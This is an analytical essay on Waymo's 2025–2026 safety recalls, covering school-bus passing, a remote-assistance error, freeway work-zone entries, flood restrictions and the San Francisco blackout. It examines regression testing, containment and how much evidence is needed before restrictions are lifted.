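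Waymo may well have run a regression test of this kind. If so, it was too short or too small, or it used the wrong encounters. Road testing just before the release would have helped little, because most American schools are closed for much of the summer, so cars meet few school buses.

In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, written early in 2026, Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about thirty years, asks why Waymo had not found or acted on the behaviour if it was old, and how it got through validation if it was new. If it was new, he adds, miles driven on earlier software evidently did not predict safety around school buses. Waymo says the behaviour was new, so this second objection applies. The case is a real example, rather than one with hypothetical numbers, of the problem of carrying evidence from one software release to the next.

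### How an improvement makes a system worse

Engineers who build learned systems have known about this kind of problem for at least a decade. Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google called it entanglement in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), and summarized it as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A learned model mixes its inputs, so changing one input can alter how the model uses all the others.

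Entanglement also occurs between models. A system that combines the outputs of two models may work well because they make different mistakes. If engineers improve one model but its remaining mistakes now coincide with the other's, the combination can become less accurate. A component can also come to rely on the faults of the component before it. If a predictor always overestimates how long buses will wait, engineers will tune the planner to compensate, and correcting the predictor will then make the planner move too early.

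Average scores hide such effects. Imagine a predictor that judges when 10,000 stationary buses will leave, of which 9,900 are city buses and 100 are school buses. The old version misjudges 500 city buses and no school buses. The new version corrects 300 of these errors but misjudges 20 school buses, so the total becomes

500 − 300 + 20 = 220.

The update has more than halved the error rate by the usual measure, but the number of misjudged school buses has risen from zero to twenty. A car that misjudges a school bus may drive past its stop arm, whereas misjudging a city bus delays it by only a few seconds.

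*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong et al., 2021) uses the term "negative flips" for such cases, in which the old model was right and the new one is wrong. It proposes training the new model to stay close to the old one on examples the old one handled correctly. This could help with the twenty school buses if the training data contain some. It does not address changes that no one would count as errors in the predictor, such as a slightly earlier departure time that happens to cross a threshold in the planner.

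Developers therefore need to compare whole systems as well as models. They can run the old and new releases on the same recordings and review every scene in which only the new one breaks a traffic rule. Reviewers can read a change to hand-written code and may notice a problem, but retraining a network changes millions of numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them that the car will now treat stationary buses differently.

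But a company can't forbid every regression. Sculley and colleagues warned of an "improvement deadlock", in which engineers cannot improve any component without making the system worse. A strict rule would probably have to cover only a short list of behaviours, with trade-offs allowed elsewhere. Koopman proposes federal test criteria for much the same list: school buses, stop signs, red lights, pedestrian crossings and railway crossings. He accepts that such tests would not prove a car safe, but they would keep clearly incapable cars off the road and give regulators a firmer basis for recalls.

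Wendy Ju, a researcher in human-robot interaction at Cornell Tech, told The Verge (2026) that it is hard to know what to design around without some idea of everything that might happen. Her point applies less to school buses than to rare events such as encountering an elephant or a tornado, because every state has a specific law on school buses and they run at published times.

### From the first event to the recall

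Waymo learned about the fault from several sources at once. The dates below come from the recall report and the Austin school district's records, as reported by CBS News and in NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the August release broadly |
| 22 September | First event that Waymo later links to the defect |
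| 25 September | First citation that Waymo links to the defect |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 29 October | Austin's school district writes to Waymo about 12 violations |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides on a hotfix |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the hotfix across the fleet |
| 20 November | The district, now counting 19 violations, demands a pause in school hours |
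| 1 December | Waymo receives its 20th citation in Austin |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

In the first event, a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then drove on. The car wasn't cited by a police officer or a camera. Waymo found the event through field monitoring, its review of what its cars do in service. In October, its engineers identified the cause while analysing a rise in the rate of such events, a kind of statistical alarm that a later section examines. This was a success for monitoring, since the behaviour led to no collision.

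It is less clear how much credit Waymo deserves for speed. Its chronology dates the discovery to October but gives no day. By the middle of that month, a video from Atlanta had spread widely and NHTSA had opened its investigation because of media reports. The agency reasoned that Waymo's cars had driven so many miles that earlier incidents of the same kind were very likely. Austin's district had cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. A contractor's staff filter the footage before the district's police decide whether to issue a citation (FOX 7 Austin, *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*), so the district's count is fairly reliable. Koopman points out that reports in Atlanta depended on someone happening to see a car. The reports may therefore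 be concentrated in Austin more because of its cameras than its traffic.

A hotfix is a software change sent out between scheduled releases. Waymo decided on this one 38 days after the first known event and finished installing it 18 days later. It installed the change in stages, which limits the damage from a bad fix but leaves some cars running the old software in the meantime. On 5 November, the day installation began, Waymo told the district that software updates were in place. The district then recorded five more violations. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) describes one in which a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

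The district concluded that the updates were not working as intended. The dates don't quite support this, because the last of the five violations happened on 14 November, three days before installation finished, and the cars involved may still have been running the old software. The violations do show that Waymo's assurance was premature. The 20th citation, on 1 December, is better evidence against the hotfix, because every affected car had it by then.

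The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo refused. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked by email whether Waymo had paused or would pause, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned a recall (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). The Safety Board decided on the recall eight days later. Even then, Waymo said that its recent fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). Waymo owned all the cars and had already updated them, so the recall changed nothing on the road and mainly put the defect and its repair on the public record.

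Waymo's refusal deserves a little sympathy. The company pointed to its very good overall record, and meeting the demand would have taken its cars off the road for about eight hours a day, when many people want to travel. Human drivers also often pass stopped school buses. The district had issued more than 6,700 citations since August, and Waymo's safety board considered human violation rates before deciding on the recall. But Koopman's rough estimate is that Waymo's cars were perhaps ten times worse than human drivers at this task. He also mentions less drastic measures, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses. NHTSA (2026) records that when Waymo's cars later had trouble on freeways, the company did restrict driving until it could find the causes.

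In early December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour practice session with two Waymo cars. School Transportation News reports that two or three more violations followed. A session like this can reveal whether a car recognises a particular model of bus, but it is weak evidence about rare failures. Even if the cars had made sixty approaches without a mistake, by the rule of three their failure rate could still have been as high as one in twenty encounters. The parking lot also had none of the surrounding traffic that might make the software treat the car as being in the way.

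### Violations the recall does not explain

Waymo linked twelve citations to the defect, all between 25 September and 14 November. Austin counted nineteen violations by 14 November, the first in the opening week of term in August, before Waymo had deployed the new release broadly. Some of the videos also show a different pattern from the one in the recall, which describes a car that yields and then changes course. NewsNation describes cars that did not stop for the bus at all, or that passed the first stop arm, halted abruptly beside the bus and then passed the second.

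The Atlanta event took place on 22 September, the same date as the first event in the recall report, but neither Waymo nor NHTSA has said that they are the same event. The car came from the bus's right side, stopped, and then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing close to children who were getting off. Waymo said that the bus was blocking a driveway its car was leaving, and that the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible. The claim about visibility is plausible for the stop arm, which was on the far side of the bus. If Waymo's account is right, the car failed to recognise the situation, and a better order of priority between two rules would not have helped.

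In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The child had run out from behind a double-parked vehicle. No school bus was involved, and NHTSA (2026) opened a separate investigation.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

On 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the hotfix reached the last car, a Waymo car without passengers was driving east along East Oltorf Street in Austin. A school bus heading west had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The road has no central divider, so traffic in both directions had to stop. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, uses video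 to reconstruct what happened.

The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another car passed on its own side of the road. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and nobody was hurt.

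The car had stopped correctly and would have been safe if it had stayed there. It left because it requested help and the human answer overrode its decision to stop. The features for priority vehicles play no part in this account. The failure involved remote assistance, which is usually described as an extra layer of protection for driverless cars.

This failure also looks like an interaction. A car's request for help is harmless if the agent answers correctly, and a wrong answer is harmless if the car has another reason to stay stopped. Here, the request and the wrong answer together led the car to drive past children boarding a bus. The car's uncertainty and the agent's error may also be correlated. Cars request help with scenes that are hard to interpret, and if the images that are hard for the software are also hard for the agent, the agent will be least reliable when the car most needs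 an answer.

School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) goes too far in its headline, because the NTSB has not determined a probable cause. The agency's investigation (HWY26FH007) covers this incident and the similar ones in Austin. Nobody has yet said publicly what the agent could see, how long they had to answer, or whether a heavy workload played a part, as it can when many cars request help at once. It is also not known why the software gave so much weight to one word.

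An obvious safeguard would be to check a "no" more strictly than a "yes", because a "yes" keeps the car still and does little harm if it is wrong, while a "no" sends the car past the bus. The software could require a second agent to agree with a "no", or refuse to move while the car's own cameras still detect flashing red lights. Cars would then occasionally block traffic behind a bus with a faulty stop arm. Nearly six weeks before the incident, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA told Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance and the criteria by which the car or the assistant could decide to proceed despite a stopped school bus.

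Two days after the East Oltorf Street incident, a Waymo car passed a bus on a special-needs route. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, five of them after the hotfix was complete. According to The Verge, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, later told a Senate hearing that the company was evaluating each incident and working with the district to collect data on different lighting patterns and conditions. This suggests that Waymo thought the remaining problem was at least partly that its cars failed to recognize the buses' signals. The hotfix may have fixed the conflict between the two rules while cars kept passing buses for other reasons.

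### The query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, to assess whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three quarters of those Waymo owns, according to St-Pierre (*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*, 2026). Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. A recall query can lead to a new or wider recall, but opening one does not mean NHTSA has found that the repair failed.

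Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which quotes the NHTSA filing, adds that the agency keeps both the total number of incidents and the number that came from Waymo confidential.

The repair may have helped more than NHTSA's statement suggests. Waymo completed it about three months into the school year, and roughly eight more months of school passed before the query. If the cars had kept passing buses at the same monthly rate, about 73 per cent of the incidents would have come after the repair. A bare majority after the repair is compatible with a fall of about 60 per cent in the monthly rate. The fleet also grew, so the rate per mile may have fallen further.

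Waymo's reply makes that favourable reading harder to defend. If no citations since March meant no incidents since March, all the later incidents happened within about four months of the repair. For them to outnumber the incidents in the three months before it, the monthly rate can have fallen by at most about a quarter. Either the repair did little at first and later changes solved the problem in spring, or incidents continued after March without citations. Uncited incidents are quite possible, because a citation requires a camera or a witness, and the first event in the recall report did not lead to one.

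Austin's figures, by contrast, show 19 violations before the repair was complete and only five in the next two months. If NHTSA counted all of these, many of the later incidents in its count must have come from other cities, from the months after January or from Waymo's own reports.

The number of incidents per encounter with a stopped school bus, broken down by software version and cause, would resolve most of this uncertainty. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for the data needed to calculate it, including how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus and which software it was running at each incident. NHTSA has not published the answers.

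## Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo kept its cars on the road while it repaired the school-bus fault. When the cars began driving into freeway work zones in April 2026, the company also restricted where they could go. Restricting where a system operates is the simplest form of containment. A car kept off freeways cannot enter a closed freeway lane, even if its software is still faulty, and the company can impose the restriction before it understands the fault. It is harder to make the restriction broad enough and to know when it is safe to lift. After each of Waymo's first two rounds of restriction and repair, its cars entered closed lanes again.

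### Thirteen entries in spring

On 11 April one Waymo car in Phoenix, Arizona, drove past signs announcing a ramp closure and into a freeway construction zone. Five more cars did the same on 19 April. These dates come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo wrote. The road authorities had planned the closures, so Waymo could in principle have known about them beforehand.

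Waymo's Field Safety Committee began meeting the next day. It restricted freeway driving until the company had taken operational measures, including "improved awareness and response to freeway closures". According to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, the committee suspended freeway driving in Phoenix. If the restriction applied only there, it was limited to where Waymo had noticed the fault, although cars elsewhere presumably had the same weakness.

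On 18 May seven cars entered lanes under construction on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area. They were driving in an open lane next to the closed one and crossed between the cones, whereas the Phoenix cars had come in past a closed ramp, so a list of ramps to avoid would not have stopped the Bay Area cars. One passenger, Elliot Slade, recalled that the car "started freaking out" near where the lanes merged (The Washington Times, 2026). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* includes a couple's account of speeding through a work zone with police behind them.

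The committee took the cars off freeways on 19 May, this time until engineers could find and address the root causes. On 8 June Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles, all the cars with the fifth-generation driving system that could use freeways without a driver. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and started returning cars to freeways on 25 June. The last car received the software on 29 June.

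### Why a car would cross the cones

Waymo said the software prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of the work zone, failed to recognise the zone, or did both.

In a hypothetical example, a car's software chooses between staying in the open lane and crossing the cones by picking the option with the lower penalty. The penalty for staying is 100 times the probability of hitting something in that lane, such as a lorry cutting in. The penalty for crossing is 10 times the software's confidence that the next lane is closed.

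| Situation | Risk of a collision in the open lane | Confidence that the next lane is closed | Cost of staying | Cost of crossing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming lorry, obvious closure | 5% | 100% | 5 | 10 | stays |
| Calm traffic, unclear closure | 1% | 30% | 1 | 3 | stays |
| Alarming lorry, unclear closure | 5% | 30% | 5 | 3 | crosses |

The lorry and the poor view of the closure push the car out of its lane only in combination, which makes this an interaction failure. The two conditions tend to coincide because traffic from the closed lane has to merge into the open one where the cones begin, so other vehicles cut in just where the car must recognise the closure. Waymo's software learned its trade-offs from data and may contain no explicit penalties like these, but any system that weighs hazards against each other can fail in this way.

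If the penalty for crossing cones were set so high that no hazard could outweigh it, the car would have a different fault. After a crash, police may direct traffic through a coned-off lane, and a car that never crossed cones would block the road.

The June software improved the recognition of work zones and gave them more weight relative to other hazards. It also made the car slow down when the car might already be inside one, which limits the harm if the other two changes fail. A closed lane may look like an unusually empty stretch of freeway, and if the software classifies it as one, the car will speed up towards the workers. Waymo also made operational changes to keep cars out of planned work zones and gave remote assistance more ways to help a car that had entered one.

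### October and November

The repair seemed to hold through the summer, but Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes the new recall report on a 6 November software update meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". The word "exposure" suggests that the update was designed more to keep cars away from closures than to help them handle one. The three cars involved on 9 November drove into lanes that construction crews had closed with cones.

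The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, cited three cars that had entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame and one that tried to get past a police traffic break on Interstate 280. Reports disagree about the dates. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, puts the Burlingame entries on 5 November and the traffic break on 6 November. But KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, places both in the previous week, and Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, puts the traffic break on Tuesday 10 November. If the later dates are right, the Burlingame cars are probably the three that entered closed lanes on 9 November. If Potter's dates are right, they are among the eight earlier incidents. Either way, the total is eleven,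 and three of the entries came after the update.

In a traffic break, patrol cars slow or stop all the traffic behind them while someone clears a hazard ahead. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes one that the highway patrol ran on Interstate 280 so that workers could remove debris. The Waymo car edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitated. Officers swerved into the gap, and the car eventually moved back into line. The highway patrol had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident.

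The June software had also improved the car's response to emergency vehicles, but Waymo described this as applying when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. Interstate 280 had patrol cars but no construction zone, so if Waymo's description is exact, the improvement would not have taken effect there.

On 11 November the DMV changed Waymo's permit to bar its driverless cars from California's freeways. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the incidents had followed the restrictions and corrective actions of May and June. When the order became public on 17 November, Waymo said it had temporarily restricted freeway driving in its other markets too. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where the cars had used freeways: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.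 Waymo continued its service on surface streets and its freeway tests with trained staff in the car.

Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. The one for closed freeway lanes, 26E086, covers 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers. The figure of 3,871, from a report mentioned in The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, is for the June recall. Unlike that recall, the new one also includes cars with the sixth-generation driving system. At the end of November, Waymo had no final remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime.

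The other recall concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand, and it did follow a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo car followed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped. A test that kept the officer in view throughout would not have revealed it. Waymo finished installing the repair on 6 November.

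### Waymo's account

Waymo says the closed-lane events caused no reported collisions or injuries and happened in unusual circumstances, and that recalls are a standard part of refining its technology. According to Potter, the company called the freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents".

The absence of collisions is weak evidence that the entries were harmless. If cars enter closed lanes eleven times without a collision, the 95 per cent upper bound on the probability of a collision is still about 24 per cent per entry. Waymo's very good crash record adds little to this evidence because its benchmarks leave out freeways.

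"Isolated" is a poor description of the dates.

| Dates in 2026 | Cars that entered closed lanes | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1 | No restriction until after 19 April |
| 19 April | 5 | Restriction and operational measures |
| 18 May | 7 | Freeway halt, then new software |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Update on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3 | State order, nationwide pause and recall |

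Fifteen of the 24 entries happened on three days. Cars that run the same software and pass the same confusing cones tend to make the same mistake, so several cars can enter the same badly recognised closure in one night. The seven entries on 18 May may therefore be closer to one piece of evidence about the software than to seven.

The lack of recorded incidents over the summer is harder to explain. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes eleven times in the forty days from 1 October to 9 November. At that rate, there would have been about 27 entries in the 98 days between their return to freeways and 1 October, but neither recall lists any from that period. A later release may have undone part of the June repair, as an update to the predictor had disrupted the cars' behaviour around school buses. The fleet may also have met more closures in autumn, or Waymo may have counted only from 1 October.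 Waymo has not published enough to tell which explanation is right. Whatever the reason, three months without a recorded entry did not show that the fault was gone.

### Restrictions that need to know where the hazards are

In May and November Waymo took its cars off freeways altogether, which required it to know only which roads are freeways. Maps record that reliably. The measures after the Phoenix entries let cars use freeways but tried to keep them away from closures, so they depended on Waymo knowing where the closures were on any given night.

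That knowledge can be wrong or incomplete. A crew may put out its cones an hour early or collect them late. The published plan may name the wrong exit or lane. Closures after crashes are unplanned, and a traffic break moves along the road with the patrol cars, so no list could have helped the car on Interstate 280.

A nearly complete list may not be enough. Suppose that a region has 500 freeway closures a month and that a company knows about 98 per cent of them. Ten remain. If forty of its cars pass each of these ten closures, and one pass in fifty goes wrong, then

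10 × 40 ÷ 50 = 8

cars enter a closed lane every month. The restriction has prevented most of the entries, but a car that meets an unlisted closure is exactly as likely to fail as before. For this reason the list works well as a supplement to a repair and badly as a substitute for one.

Waymo used a similar restriction for flooded roads. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car without passengers came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit on 20 April. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway, so the fault was in its response rather than its detection. That same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to rule out driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. The restriction reached all 3,791 affected vehicles that day, long before engineers could have written and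 tested new software.

This was a sensible use of containment, and restrictions suit floods better than lane closures. Heavy rain usually comes before a flood, and weather services measure it over wide areas, so a company can stop its cars across a district when the forecast is bad. Lane closures have no similar warning sign. But the cars' response to deep water had not changed, and a blocked drain or a burst water main can flood a road on a dry day. Waymo called the restriction an interim remedy and said it was developing a final one. NHTSA acknowledged the recall in a letter and asked for an amended report describing the final remedy.

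Banning the cars from a whole class of road makes trips take longer and puts more of the driving among pedestrians and junctions. Under either kind of restriction, the company also learns nothing about the fault from the miles its fleet drives. A car that avoids closures builds up a clean record without showing that it can handle one.

### Koopman on quick fixes

Philip Koopman, the engineer who criticised Waymo's handling of the school buses, wrote about the freeway recall in June. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, he argues that floods, school buses and work zones followed the same pattern, in which the company made a quick fix, kept operating and then had further incidents. He doubts that anyone can track every real-world hazard in real time, and concludes that "tactical operational restrictions are hard to pull off in practice".

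He also thinks a company that put safety first would have investigated and paused operations after the first Phoenix event, without waiting for five more. He complains that all three recalls came only after prominent news stories, though he grants this does not prove the stories caused them. He asks why Waymo had not treated the quick fixes as recalls from the start, whether it reports them to NHTSA, and how many other fixes the public has never heard about.

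Koopman's argument fits the April measures well. They addressed the way cars had entered closed freeway lanes in Phoenix, and a month later cars in another region entered closed lanes in a different way. The argument fits the flood recall less well. By Waymo's account, the company restricted driving on the day of the event and decided on a recall four days later, so its response was not slow. Koopman says more flood incidents followed, but the recall report, filed on 6 May, lists only the original event.

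For the June repair, Waymo kept its cars off freeways for five weeks, named causes and changed the software to address them. Cars still entered closed lanes in October, so haste cannot be the whole explanation. Koopman wonders whether a switch to end-to-end machine learning has made repairs harder. This is plausible, because engineers must retrain a learned planner and then retest everything else it does. No one outside Waymo has the evidence to say whether this happened.

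He asked what had changed that should make people believe the next fix would work. The question was fair in June, and there was more reason to ask it in November.

### Evidence for lifting a restriction

In June Waymo decided for itself when its cars could return to freeways, and it published little about why. In the version of the recall report that NHTSA received on 17 June, Waymo promised software improvements and "additional operational protocols" without saying what they were. The version with a fuller description is dated 2 July, a week after cars began returning. Neither version contains test results.

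The DMV will not let Waymo return to California's freeways until the company shows that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, according to Potter. Paoletto (2026) describes the requirement similarly in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. The DMV has set no timetable and has not said publicly how reliable the cars must be.

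It is reasonable to ask Waymo first to reproduce the fault by rebuilding each of the 24 known entries in simulation and showing that the old software crosses the cones and the new software does not. If the old software stays out of the cones, the simulation lacks whatever caused the failure, and a good result for the new software means little. The simulation must also be closed-loop, with the Waymo car and the surrounding vehicles responding to each other as they would on the road.

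Trained staff can take test cars past real closures and count every time they have to steer the car away from the cones. This measures how often the repaired car fails on real roads, which simulation cannot settle. By the rule of three, Waymo would need 1,500 closures without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that a car enters fewer than one closure in 500. A hundred test cars that each passed two closures a night would need about eight nights, just within the nine days between the first installation and the return to freeways. It is not known whether Waymo gathered this much evidence.

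But one in 500 may be too high for a large fleet. If its cars pass closures 2,000 times a month, that rate still allows four entries a month. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 closures, or 150 nights with the same test cars. The closures should also differ, because forty passes by the same cones are not forty independent trials. A region may not have enough different closures for a hundred cars.

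Waymo should run these tests without giving the car its list of planned closures, so that every closure stands in for one that nobody reported, which is the situation that led to trouble. If the car had the list, a good result could mean only that the list was accurate that night. Traffic breaks and lanes full of emergency vehicles need separate tests, preferably staged with the police.

No feasible amount of testing would rule out another entry into a closed freeway lane, so Waymo should return only a few cars to the freeways at first and decide in advance what would make it withdraw them. In autumn, its cars entered closed lanes eight times in about five weeks, and Waymo responded with an update but kept the cars on freeways. A rule that took every car off the freeways after the second entry could have prevented up to nine of the eleven entries.

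## Robotaxi fleets that stopped all at once

A single Waymo car could have revealed the school-bus fault or the freeway fault if it had encountered the right bus or cones, but other failures appear only in a fleet. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars could cross junctions without working lights, but many stopped and blocked streets because they all needed help from the same remote staff that evening. Three months later, at least a hundred driverless cars run by Baidu, the Chinese internet company, stopped on roads in Wuhan.

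### The San Francisco blackout

The power cut began with a fire at a substation owned by PG&E, the region's electricity company. According to Smart Cities Dive (2025), the outage started at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later, when about 130,000 customers had no electricity.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asks remote staff to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced this check out of caution in its early days, and it had worked in smaller outages. That Saturday the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but their requests arrived faster than staff could answer them.

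The sequence below combines two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Waymo (2026) filed one, and SFMTA filed the other, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), on behalf of itself and the city's fire, police and emergency departments.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
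| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above their usual number |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out for Natoma and 7th Streets; a disabled Waymo car delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew on Grant Avenue, and is still on hold at 5:53 |
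| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives its largest number of reports about stationary cars |

Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. The city's records only partly support this. Besides the car at the substation, a resident reported a stopped robotaxi at a dark junction at about half past two (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025, *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout*). These may have been isolated stops before the main surge.

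Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to fetch the car in at least 63 cases, according to the county's transport planning authority, SFCTA (2026). The authority writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but Waymo's figure counts stops, and one car can stop several times.

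Some of the stops were unrelated to dark signals, but even if all of them had been related, more than three quarters of the 7,000 crossings would have involved no long wait. The cars therefore did fairly well on average, though that did not help the patient waiting for the ambulance. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), whose members compete with Waymo, complains that the company has not disclosed the number of requests, the response times or how many cars stood at junctions. The complaint is fair, because outsiders need those figures to work out how close the whole system came to stopping completely.

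Reports peaked after Waymo had suspended its service. A suspension prevents new trips, but cars already on the street still have to get through the same dark junctions to reach a depot or a parking space.

Waymo's telephone line for emergency services also became overloaded. Dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. In June 2025, dispatchers had already made five calls during another emergency without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that in December the mayor telephoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the roads.

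### Did the mobile networks fail?

The blackout also disrupted mobile phone networks, and several experts first suspected that the cars had lost contact with remote assistance. A Waymo spokesperson partly confirmed this two days later, telling Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell that the outage's effect on "local connectivity" had delayed some answers. Waymo blamed the number of requests, and did not mention connectivity, in its account the next day and in its January filing.

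Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, lists three possible explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The cars may have been out of contact, they may have rejected the advice they received, or Waymo may have lacked a good system for sorting and assigning requests when there were more than its staff could handle. The third fits Waymo's later account best. A complete loss of contact also seems unlikely because nearly all the cars eventually drove on. Poor connections probably made a staffing problem worse, but Waymo has not published enough to show by how much.

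Either way, this was a common-cause failure. The power cut darkened the traffic signals, which increased the number of requests, and it weakened the connections that carried the answers. It also jammed the streets, which gave cars more reasons to stop, and affected Waymo's own buildings. It brought the city's emergency dispatchers about 40 per cent more calls than on an average day, while some of them were on hold with Waymo.

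### A queue of stationary cars

A small model shows how such a backlog can grow. Suppose a city has 800 robotaxis and remote staff can clear 20 requests a minute, or 1,200 an hour. On a normal day each moving car makes one request an hour, so staff receive at most 800 an hour and cars wait only briefly.

Then the lights go out, and each moving car makes three requests an hour. If all 800 cars kept moving they would make 2,400 requests, twice what staff can clear, so a queue forms. But a car that is waiting for an answer makes no new requests. Let S be the number of cars standing. The moving cars add 3 × (800 − S) cars an hour to the queue, and staff release 1,200, so S changes at a rate of

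3 × (800 − S) − 1,200 = 1,200 − 3S cars an hour.

This is zero at S = 400, so the queue stops growing when half the fleet is stopped. Releasing 400 cars at 1,200 an hour takes 20 minutes, so each car alternates between driving for 20 minutes on average and waiting for 20 minutes.

The queue builds up quickly. After t hours, the number of cars in the queue is 400 × (1 − e^(−3t)). That is about 157 cars after ten minutes and 374 after 55 minutes, the time between the surge at Waymo and the suspension. A company that takes an hour to react will face almost the full queue of 400.

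There is also a sharp threshold at 1.5 requests per car per hour. Above it, 1,200/r cars are moving and the rest are standing, where r is the number of requests each car makes per hour.

| Requests per moving car per hour | Cars moving | Cars standing | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nearly all | few | short |
| 1.5 | the limit | – | – |
| 2 | 600 | 200 | 10 minutes |
| 3 | 400 | 400 | 20 minutes |
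| 6 | 200 | 600 | 30 minutes |

The size of the fleet matters as much as the number of requests each car makes. At three requests an hour per car, 100 cars would use a quarter of the staff's capacity, and 400 would reach the limit. This is presumably why Waymo's confirmation check worked in earlier outages. The check failed in December, but neither it nor the individual cars had to get worse for that to happen.

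The model's numbers are invented, and Waymo's backlog was much milder. The model's cars make 1,200 stops an hour, each lasting about 20 minutes, whereas Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in eleven hours. Waymo would not tell the city's supervisors how many remote operators it has per car. The Voice of San Francisco reports a total of about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. If all 70 were on duty and served only San Francisco, each would have three and a half minutes per request at 20 requests a minute.

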